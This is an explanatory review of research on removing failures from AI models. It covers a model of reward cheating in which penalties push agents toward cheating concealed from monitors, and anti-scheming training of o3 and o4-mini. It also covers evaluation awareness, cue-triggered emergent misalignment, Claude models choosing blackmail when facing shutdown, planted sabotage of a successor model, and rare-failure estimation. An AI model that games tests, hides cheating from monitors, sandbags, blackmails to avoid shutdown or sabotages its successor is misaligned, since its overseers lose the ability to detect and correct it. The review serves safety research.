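Hochberg's mathematical model concerns cheating, by which he means earning the reward for a task without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests its program is supposed to pass. Some tasks cannot be solved honestly, and the agent may not know which. On each task, the agent works honestly, cheats overtly, cheats in a concealed way, or reports that the task cannot be solved. Cheating counts as concealed if the monitor detects it less often than overt cheating, whatever the reason.

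Success earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task subtracts h from the payoff, cheating of either kind subtracts k, and concealing it subtracts a further c. The monitor detects overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K. The agent has learned in training to assign probability w to a task of this kind being unsolvable. The average payoffs under three possible corrections are as follows.

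| Action | Before correction | Penalty | Reward removed | Penalty plus payment for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | (1 − w)(1 − h) | (1 − w)(1 − h) | (1 − w)(1 − h) | (1 − w)(1 − h) |
| Overt cheating | 1 − k | 1 − d_O − k | −k | 1 − d_O − k |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − k − c | 1 − d_K − k − c | −k − c | 1 − d_K − k − c |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | r(1 − σ(1 − w)) |

The penalty withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. Subtracting the payoff of overt cheating from that of concealed cheating shows that concealment pays better if

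d_O − d_K > c

Concealed cheating beats overt cheating when the detection it avoids is worth more than the extra effort it takes. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, with h = 0.05, k = 0.01 and c = 0.02. Before the correction, overt cheating yields a net reward of 0.99 and is the best choice on every task. Under the penalty, it yields 0.09, while concealed cheating yields 0.87.

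Whether the agent then cheats depends on how likely it thinks the task is to be unsolvable. If it is sure that it can solve the task, honest work yields a reward of 0.95, which beats concealed cheating, so the penalty works as intended. If it is sure that it can't, honest work yields nothing and concealed cheating is better. With these values, the agent switches to concealed cheating once its probability that the task is unsolvable, w, exceeds about 0.08. If a fifth of the tasks are unsolvable and the agent can't tell which, it will therefore use concealed cheating on all of them, including those it could have solved.

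A better monitor would have to catch 97% of concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks to remove the incentive for it. A penalty on top of the lost reward could also work if the monitor never flagged honest work as cheating, but the penalty would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward. The developer could not calculate the size of the penalty from the monitor's reports, because it depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

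The change also takes time, because concealed cheating may be very rare when the penalty starts and has to spread before it matters. The delay grows with the logarithm of its rarity, so concealed cheating that starts a million times rarer than overt cheating takes only twice as long to overtake it as concealed cheating that starts a thousand times rarer. Until then the correction can look like a complete success, and in some of Hochberg's simulations the training ended before the concealed cheating had spread.

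### Alternatives to a penalty

Removing the reward is the most reliable of the three corrections in the model. The developer repairs whatever made cheating rewarding, for instance by scoring programs with tests that the agent cannot alter. Cheating of either kind then has a negative payoff at every level of belief, and hiding it lowers the payoff further. Finding all the flaws is difficult, however. Developers repair those that their monitors reveal, so the flaws that remain may be the ones that reward undetected cheating. Attempts to cheat also disappear slowly if they reduce the agent's payoff only a little.

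When a penalty is unavoidable, the developer can add a reward r for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable. On tasks where honest work earns nothing, the agent can then earn reward without cheating. To discourage false reports, the developer checks a share σ of all such reports and gives no reward for those found to be wrong. In the example above, with r = 1 and a fifth of the reports checked, reporting earns the most once w exceeds 0.35. When w is between 0.08 and 0.35, concealed cheating still earns the most.

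Checking fewer reports would narrow that gap, because an unsure agent would risk less by reporting. The gap disappears when about 14% of reports are checked. Below that share, the agent starts to report tasks that it had a good chance of solving. The developer can't easily find the right share, since it again depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses. In simulations of a single neural network with Adam, a standard method of adjusting weights, if the developer introduced the reward for reports together with the penalty, honest reports never displaced concealed cheating by the end of training. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this outcome in nearly all runs.

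Hochberg says it is untested whether his model applies to the training of language models. He lists nine published experiments that broadly fit it, including some in which training against a monitor left misbehaviour in place but made it harder to detect. None of them measured the costs and detection probabilities in his formulas, or tested whether the outcome depends on belief about solvability. His own analysis of 266 published training runs does not support the idea that heavier penalties lead to more hidden failure. The runs rewarded models for passing a visible coding test and penalised signs of deception. In 72% of the runs without a penalty and 14% of those with the heaviest penalty, models commonly wrote programs that passed the visible test but did much worse on the full set of tests.

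The model is therefore better evidence of what could go wrong than of what usually does. But its central condition is easy to meet, and some developers take the risk seriously. One is OpenAI, whose agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. When its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged and cites this risk as the reason.

### What a falling count of failures can show

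If use stays the same and the judge recognises failures, a falling number of failures per hour is good evidence that a system is improving. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, accept that growth models can predict reliability accurately when they have enough failure data from representative use. A raw count of faults is weaker evidence. In two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults found before release were in modules that hardly ever failed afterwards. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers had examined those modules most thoroughly, though they had no data on testing effort to confirm this. A low fault count may likewise reflect a lack of testing.

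Two systems can fail at the same rate but differ in how much further correction would help. Koopman's two fleets would each record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles if nobody fixed anything. The first fleet would meet the same 100 surprises about ten times each, while nearly all of the second fleet's would be different, with only about five kinds occurring more than once. A developer who keeps meeting new kinds of failure should therefore expect little from fixing them one by one. It is hard to tell whether two failures are of the same kind without knowing their causes, because similar mistakes can have different triggers.

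A falling count is least informative when the monitor that does the counting is also used to guide training. In the cheating example, suppose a fifth of the tasks are unsolvable and the agent knows which. Before the penalty, it cheats overtly on every task, and the monitor flags 90% of them. Afterwards, it cheats only on the unsolvable fifth and conceals it, and the monitor flags 2% of all tasks. The number of flagged tasks has fallen by a factor of 45, although cheating has fallen only by a factor of five.

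Hochberg proposes comparing the count with that of a second monitor that the developer doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions of the model. If the second monitor detected 60% of concealed cheating, it would flag 12% of the tasks, and the gap between 2% and 12% would reveal the problem. The developer would first have to measure both monitors' error rates, because a second monitor that often flags honest work would also produce a gap. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because the second monitor may miss concealed cheating just as often as the first.

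## Experiments in training failures out of language models

Further training helps most when one correction removes a whole family of failures, and least when the model learns to fail only in situations that nobody checks. Since 2022, several research groups have tested which of these happens in language models by training against a chosen failure, measuring how often it still occurs, and then looking for it in situations the training did not cover.

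### An early attempt at very high reliability

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested whether training could bring a failure rate close to zero on an easy task (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The researchers had a language model add one sentence to pieces of fan fiction, and counted a failure whenever a character was injured in the new sentence. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for the chance of an injury and rejected it unless that chance was very low. The first model kept proposing sentences until one passed.

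Before any adversarial training, this filter already reduced the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%. The group then paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss, and gave them a tool that suggested words to lower the classifier's score. After the group retrained the classifier on these examples, the contractors needed about twice as long to find another injury that it missed.

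However, the retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. A sample of about 100,000 continuations contained 2,447 injuries, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of them. A classifier that missed two could have a true average, over many such samples, of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 misses, so even a large improvement could have gone unnoticed.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) conceded that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. A colleague took only about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier assigned it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, so the training data included few blatant ones. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had largely learned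 to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks.

### Training models not to act covertly

Three years later, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, obtained a much larger reduction across a much wider range of situations. They were concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports no evidence that the models of the time pursued such goals over long periods. The researchers therefore counted a simpler behaviour, covert action, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

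In one test, OpenAI's o3 had to grade a record of an earlier exam on which it had deliberately done badly. The instructions implied that an honest grade would keep the model from being released. In a few runs, o3 wrote in its reasoning that nobody was checking that reasoning, and then graded the record as honest work.

The training method, deliberative alignment, starts with a page of written principles. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and others require the model to refuse and report the problem when it cannot comply. The researchers put the principles in the prompt, had the model attempt tasks, and kept the attempts in which it acted openly and reasoned from the principles. They then trained it on those attempts with the principles removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall them unaided.

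The researchers then ran a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for its actions. They left its reasoning out of the reward because Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, had found that penalising visible signs of cheating can lead a model to hide them.

The training tasks were narrow. Each gave the model a goal it could reach only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to decline and say why. A second set of tasks looked almost the same but allowed an honest solution, so a model that refused everything would score badly. The tests were much broader, consisting of 26 evaluations that other researchers built independently. These had more than 180 environments, in settings from software work to strategic games, and covered sabotage, cheating and deliberate underperformance.

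On these tests, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. Training on one kind of covert action greatly reduced many other kinds, as a developer would hope if failures come in large families. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, who presented the work in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), had expected a smaller effect.

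The figures are conservative. About six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind every flagged case and counted only those in which the model clearly stated an intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the rates, both before and after training.

### The failures that remained

In some of the remaining cases, the model acted covertly without mentioning the principles. In others it cited them and then broke them. Very occasionally it invented a principle, such as that it should lie. The researchers could not explain these patterns. Hobbhahn said it was not always clear why a model kept acting covertly in one environment but stopped in another.

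Whether 0.4% is low depends on how many tasks the model performs. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one covert action in 1,000 tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

A user who gives the model ten tasks has a 96% chance of no covert actions, but a company that gives it 1,000 tasks has only a 2% chance. The company should still expect only about four covert actions, down from about 130 before the training. For a 95% chance of none, the rate would have to be about 0.005%, nearly eighty times lower than it is after training.

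These figures apply to tasks like those in the tests, which the researchers designed to make covert action useful. Everyday work probably offers fewer such opportunities. But OpenAI also tested the model on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, and there training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. A typical deception in such conversations is claiming to have fixed a user's code without having done so.

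OpenAI warns against comparing these rates directly with the others, because it measured them differently. Still, the training only roughly halved deception in realistic conversations, compared with a thirtyfold reduction on the purpose-built tests. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller. One possible reason is that the model recognised the purpose-built tests as tests.

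### Evaluation awareness as a confounder

A model could have passed the 26 evaluations because it learned not to act covertly, or because it learned to recognise tests of honesty and behave well during them. The second would produce the same scores without reducing covert actions in ordinary use.

The training increased how often the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being evaluated. The share of runs with such a statement rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

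To find out whether this awareness changed behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning partway through a task and let the model continue. By Hobbhahn's figures, removing remarks about being tested raised covert actions from 13% to 24%. Inserting such remarks into reasoning that had none reduced covert actions from 24% to 18%. Awareness of the test therefore caused some, but far from all, of the good behaviour.

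The trained o3 made these remarks in 4.5% of runs. If removing them also raised covert actions by 11 percentage points in those runs, the overall rate would rise by roughly half a point. That is a small part of the 12.6-point fall, so stated awareness cannot explain most of the improvement. But it is more than the remaining measured rate of 0.4%, so the true rate could easily be twice that. Unstated awareness could raise it further.

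Ordinary training for ability raises evaluation awareness much more. In one experimental OpenAI run without safety training, the share of answers that mentioned an evaluation grew from 2.0% to 20.6%. In some tasks, the later version of the model searched the computer for the program that would grade it before looking at the task itself. OpenAI has since found similar increases in reasoning about tests in models newer than o3.

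When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its output mentioned being tested in 54% of runs on the strictest count and 80% on a slightly looser one. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the results. In July 2026, Apollo reported that visible misbehaviour was falling in the leading models, but that reinforcement learning of the kind used for commercial models made them more likely to do whatever they predicted their grader would reward.

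### Failures that return with a cue

A model can also pass a test because the test lacks the trigger for its failure. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using emergent misalignment, a fault that Betley and others had discovered earlier. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

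The researchers tried three remedies from earlier work: diluting the bad training data with good data, training the model on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. A changed prompt might, for instance, have the user request insecure code for a security class. All three removed most or all of the misalignment on the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers then asked the same questions with a cue from the bad training data.

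| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
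| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

The cues were harmless in themselves. For the models trained on a mixture that included insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The recipe model gave misaligned answers to a question about boredom on a fishing trip, but not to the same question about a road trip.

How much such a fault matters depends on the operational profile. If one in a hundred requests to the GPT-4o model in the second row carried the Python cue, those requests would add about 0.2 percentage points to its overall failure rate. In a programming product where every request carried the cue, the model would fail on more than a fifth of requests. A developer who didn't know about the insecure code in the training data would have little reason to test for that cue.

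In the original experiments, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary prompts and 65% of prompts that resembled coding tasks. Training on good conversations afterwards reduced misalignment to 0.41% and worked far better than mixing them in with the insecure code. Even when only 5% of the mixture was insecure code, the Python cue could still bring out misaligned answers.

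Adding a fixed instruction to the training prompts had the least predictable effects. This technique, called inoculation prompting, tells the model to behave badly during training, in the hope that it will behave well without the instruction. In one experiment, the bad data consisted of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained on this data without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in the same format, while seven of ten inoculated models did so in at most 1%.

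When the researchers put the training instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. It was also substantial under an instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". But with a differently worded inoculation, the behaviour returned only under instructions very close to the original, so it is unclear how common such broad triggers are.

These were small experiments with supervised fine-tuning, and commercial training differs in ways that may help. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 even more.

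Dubiński and colleagues also cite work by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning similar to the company's normal practice. In a realistic example of the problem from the same work, safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

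### Whether suppression survives further training

Developers usually keep training a model after a safety correction, so the OpenAI and Apollo researchers gave the corrected o4-mini further training, mostly in coding, amounting to more than a hundred times what they had used for the correction. Although none of this training was meant to teach deception, covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model also cited the principles less often, in 65.8% of runs instead of 81.5%, and sometimes wrote that finishing the task mattered more than the principles.

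In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared how durably different kinds of training suppress misaligned behaviors. They used two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it. The first cheats on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a senior researcher believes the answer is E. The second was trained on insecure code and learned to give harmful answers in general, without any specific trigger.

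To measure the cheating model's exploit rate, the researchers took the questions it answered correctly without a hint and counted how often a hint changed its answer to the planted wrong one. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an exploit rate of 26.1% before any of this training and 70.3% after learning to cheat.

They then tried to remove the cheating in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning showed the model questions with hints, each followed by sound reasoning and the right answer. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, had it write several answers to each question and compared their scores. If an answer earns reward r, and its group has average reward μ and standard deviation σ, training adjusts the weights in proportion to

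(r − μ)/σ

Answers that score above their group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely.

GRPO teaches a model little about a failure that has become rare. If every answer in a group is good, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Because the model hardly ever begins a bad answer, it gets little practice in recovering from one. Later training may make such beginnings common again, and the model would then continue them into bad answers, as it did before.

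The researchers' own method, PEARL, gives the model the missing practice in recovering from a bad start. It collects bad answers from the faulty model before the correction starts. During training, it cuts these answers off at random points and has the model continue from there. The model also makes ordinary attempts from scratch. When the model continues a bad answer, only the continuation earns a reward and changes the weights. For example, the model may receive an answer that has already begun to follow the hint, and it earns a reward if it still reaches the right option.

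The exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B were as follows.

| Method | After the correction | After 6,000 further examples of unrelated reasoning | After 2,000 further examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The middle column is more worrying for ordinary practice, because 6,000 reasoning examples roughly doubled the rate of cheating under all three methods, even though they were not meant to bring it back. The last column is a harsher test, but the corrections still gave some protection. Training on 2,000 examples, most of them showing cheating, had originally brought the rate to 70.3%. A similar number of examples raised it to only about half that level after fine-tuning or GRPO, and to less than a third after PEARL.

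PEARL did best on the model with general misalignment. In the main comparison, GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone reduced the rate of harmful answers from 29.5% to 3.83%, GRPO reduced it to 3.15% and PEARL to 1.02%. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.82% with fine-tuning alone, 6.28% with GRPO and below 2% with PEARL. Training on unrelated reasoning examples did not bring this fault back under any of these methods, so the danger that ordinary further training will bring a fault back depends on the fault.

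Part of PEARL's advantage could have come from the extra answers the model generates in training. To check this, the researchers ran GRPO with 24 answers per prompt, the same number as PEARL. After the 18,000 examples, the model trained with this version of GRPO gave harmful answers 1.50% of the time, compared with 0.12% for the model trained with PEARL.

In one setting, supervised fine-tuning worked better than PEARL, though it is simpler. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, resisted 500 new examples of cheating equally well after either method, but it resisted 2,000 better after fine-tuning. He and colleagues attribute this to the fault's narrow trigger, since a developer who knows that hints cause the fault can write examples that correct it directly. The general misalignment had no such trigger, so they had to use general safety data. PEARL also needs a stock of bad answers and a judge that can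 recognise them, so it works only on failures that somebody has already found.

### Training that carried over to new situations

The most favourable evidence that training can remove a serious failure comes from Anthropic's work on blackmail by its models. In 2025 the company published tests that put models in fictional dilemmas, such as facing shutdown with a chance to blackmail the engineer responsible. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation.

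*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the work, concludes that the behaviour did not come from rewards in normal training. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat, with no examples of a model acting on its own with software tools. In this unfamiliar setting, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

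The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model had behaved well. Misbehaviour across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

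A different set of examples did equally well. In these, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, but does not face the dilemma itself or use tools. The researchers then had the model rewrite its advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants the model to have. This set needed only 3 million tokens, or word fragments, against 85 million for the scenarios that resembled the tests. When the researchers skipped the final rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the quality of the advice mattered a great deal.

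The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the tests brought little improvement. Commercial models showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very unlike those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

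In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped slightly, even though the model did not need the tools.

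These results count against the view that training only hides failures. The fault arose by itself in a commercial model, and the best training improved behaviour in situations it had not covered. The results give less support to training without any idea of the cause, because the researchers first identified a gap in the earlier training and then chose material to fill it. However, they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

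The perfect scores are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the first model to achieve a perfect score, had been trained on scenarios similar to the test. Later models had not, but their training data may have included discussion of the published test. In a follow-up study of other simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Kutasov and colleagues say their checks cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose a catastrophic action.

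### Planted faults and small samples

Nobody intended the covert actions of o3 or the blackmail by Claude, whereas researchers planted the faults in the two 2026 studies on triggers and durability. Planting a fault lets researchers know its trigger in advance and produce failures often enough to count. But a fault learned from a few thousand uniform examples may be easier to remove, or more likely to return, than one that grew out of many kinds of training. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a trade-off in which model organisms that show a fault more reliably tend to be less like anything commercial training would produce.

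In the OpenAI and Apollo study, the researchers also planted a fault, teaching a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor before they gave it the safety training. The training suppressed most of the secret sabotage. When the model still sabotaged the successor, it usually did so openly, and in one case it emailed people to tell them. With effort, the researchers could still find secret sabotage. They had not taught the model to resist the safety training, though, and Apollo Research expects the training to work less well on a model that recognises what is happening and pretends to comply.

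Some faults that researchers plant in a model also occur naturally. GPT-OSS-20B already followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat. After that training, PEARL reduced the rate to 2.0%, so it evidently removed natural failures of this kind as well as planted ones.

The small number of trials limits the precision of all these results. The exploit rates come from 200 questions. The corrected model answered fewer than 120 of them correctly without a hint, so a rate of 2.0% means two or three questions per run. The general misalignment rates come from 800 answers. Without the preliminary fine-tuning, GRPO left two of those answers misaligned (0.25%) and PEARL left one (0.13%).

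The measured share of harmful answers also depends on the judge. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 3.75%, 8.25% or 12.05%, depending on which of three alternative judges was used. For PEARL, the three results were much closer, all at 0.5% or less.

Some versions of PEARL produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, 100 for each of eight questions. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.375%, or nearly four per 1,000 answers. That limit applies only to the eight questions tested. Asking them a million times would give a much tighter limit but no information about how often the model fails on other questions.

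## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

Once training has made a failure rare, a test long enough to count it may cost more than a developer can afford. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, n trials produce about np failures, and chance alone makes that count vary by about √(np). The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore

√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

Estimating a failure rate p with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, and so about 100/p trials. A rate of one in a million therefore takes 100 million trials to measure, and a rate of one in a billion takes 100 billion. By the rule of three, only three million trials without a failure are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a rate is no higher than one in a million.

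Developers still mostly estimate failure rates by counting the failures they see in testing. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that flagged 0.17% of OpenAI o1's answers to 100,000 test prompts as deceptive. That is about 170 answers, enough for a good estimate, but a failure a thousand times rarer would probably not have appeared. Engineers and statisticians have two older techniques for such cases, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, and researchers have recently adapted both to language models.

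### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which failures are common, and then corrects for the alteration. Let f(y) be the probability of output y in normal use and g(y) its probability under the altered distribution. After N draws from the altered distribution, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/N) Σ f(yᵢ)/g(yᵢ)

where the sum includes only the draws that fail. The ratio f/g is the weight of a draw. If the alteration made an output a thousand times more common, each appearance of it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

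Suppose a model can fail in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, and an altered version fails in that way half the time. Each failure of the altered version is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is two in a million. A hundred draws from the altered version then give an estimate of the original model's failure rate with 10% precision, which would take 100 million draws from the original model.

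Suppose a system can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in two million. The altered version fails in the first way half the time, but in the second way only once in ten million draws. A typical test contains no failures of the second kind, so the estimate is about half the true rate, and nothing in the results reveals the error. If one such failure does turn up in a test of a thousand draws, its weight is 5, and the estimate jumps to about 0.005, which is 5,000 times too high. Any single test is therefore misleading, even though the average over endless repetitions is correct. A good alteration has to make every way of failing more common by a similar factor.

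### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. It needs a score that measures how close each trial came to failing. The tester runs N trials, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, and copies them until there are N again. Each copy then undergoes small random changes, and the tester rejects any change that takes it below the score needed to survive. The top tenth of this new group are the survivors of the next level, and so on until the trials reach the failure itself. The failure rate is the product of the shares that survived:

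p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

Six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, multiply to a failure rate of one in a million. Estimating a probability of 0.1 from N independent trials gives a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N), or 9/N, and the errors from six levels add up to 54/N. For a relative error of 10%, the total squared error must be 0.01, so each level needs 5,400 trials. All six levels together need 32,400 trials, about 3,000 times fewer than counting failures directly.

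This figure assumes ideal conditions. Real applications need more trials, because copies resemble the trials they came from and so carry less information than independent trials. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that uses 20,000 trials per level, or 100,000 in all, to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000. Counting failures directly would take ten million trials.

The score must also rise gradually towards failure. A calendar program that mishandles 29 February works on 28 February, so no date is nearly a failure and splitting has no intermediate scores to use.

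### Three quantities that share a name

The overall failure rate over random inputs is p = Σ P(x) · q(x), where P(x) is the probability of input x and q(x) is how often the model fails when given x repeatedly. Some methods estimate q(x) for one fixed input, some estimate p, and others forecast the largest q(x) that will occur among a large number of uses.

The earlier pair of models, which both fail once in a million uses, shows how far these can differ.

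| Quantity | Same small chance on every request | Always fails on a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on an ordinary fixed request | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Failure rate over random requests | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Largest chance of failure on any of a billion requests | 1 in a million | 1 |

### Random inputs to small models

Most of this research builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an Alignment Research Center study of random inputs. Wu and Hilton studied how often three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, ranked a chosen token first as the continuation of a random text. They used eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish and Python code, and drew each token independently of the others. To learn the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3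 billion) of each kind. They then chose target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" includes two methods that use importance sampling. The first calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target output's score, then makes the tokens that raise it more common in the sampled inputs. It treats positions separately, so it can miss combinations of tokens. The second can find these combinations because it moves through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, where tokens probably interact more.

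The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs instead of searching for failing ones. It records the model's activations, the internal numbers the model uses to calculate its output, and estimates how often they would reach values that make the model output the target token. The best version splits each recorded set of activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. 65,536 runs can then supply about 4.3 billion artificial cases. If the parts are not independent, the estimate is biased.

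Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat the best constant guess, but importance sampling does not work if nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Treating the output as random makes it easy to calculate how often a particular hash occurs, even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

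### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

To compare methods, researchers must decide how bad each error is. If R is the true rate divided by the estimate, Wu and Hilton score an estimate by

loss = R − ln R − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits a developer who fears false reassurance more than false alarms. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which their methods often returned, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer with a real system has no true rates to fit. They propose a scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate. Like the earlier rule, theirs is proper, meaning that reporting an honest best estimate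 gives the best expected score.

GA-AMLS, a new estimator, applies multilevel splitting to activations. It fits a distribution to activations recorded on ordinary inputs, using one that makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does. It scores each activation by the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor. It then repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring activations, copies them, moves the copies in random steps guided by the fitted distribution, and raises the score threshold, until the target token ranks first.

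On Wu and Hilton's test, the ranking of the methods depended on the scoring rule. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older extrapolation method on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better than GA-AMLS because the older method's estimates tended to be too high. This bias is not a reliable margin of safety, because it comes from a false assumption of independence and may not raise the estimates in another model.

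GA-AMLS depends on how well the fitted distribution describes extreme activations, which rarely appear in the data. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in that range. Some of the extreme activations it reaches may also not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

The true rates used for reference are also uncertain. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs yield only about four occurrences, so the reference rate has a relative error of about 48%. That is small compared with the estimators' errors, but it makes any method hard to check at such low rates.

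### Random outputs from a fixed prompt

Yang and colleagues estimated equally low rates for random outputs from one fixed prompt. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to fail more often, which is the reverse of safety training. Importance sampling then draws outputs from the copy and weights each one by comparing the probabilities that the copy and the original model assign to its words. During training, a penalty for departing from the original model discourages the copy from producing only a few easy kinds of failure.

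Hardly any output fails at first, so the training needs a signal that is informative even when no failure occurs. Yang and colleagues consider an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete data. The signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command, whether or not it has the extra permissions. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless outputs. A signal that misses some ways of failing is more dangerous, because the copy may hardly ever fail in those ways. The estimate will then usually be too low, even though the observed weights can look stable.

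Most of the tests involved estimating how often a particular token appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but their true rates can be measured to within about 1%, even near one in a billion. The model assigns a probability to the token at every step, even when it outputs a different one, and adding up these probabilities over ordinary outputs gives the rate.

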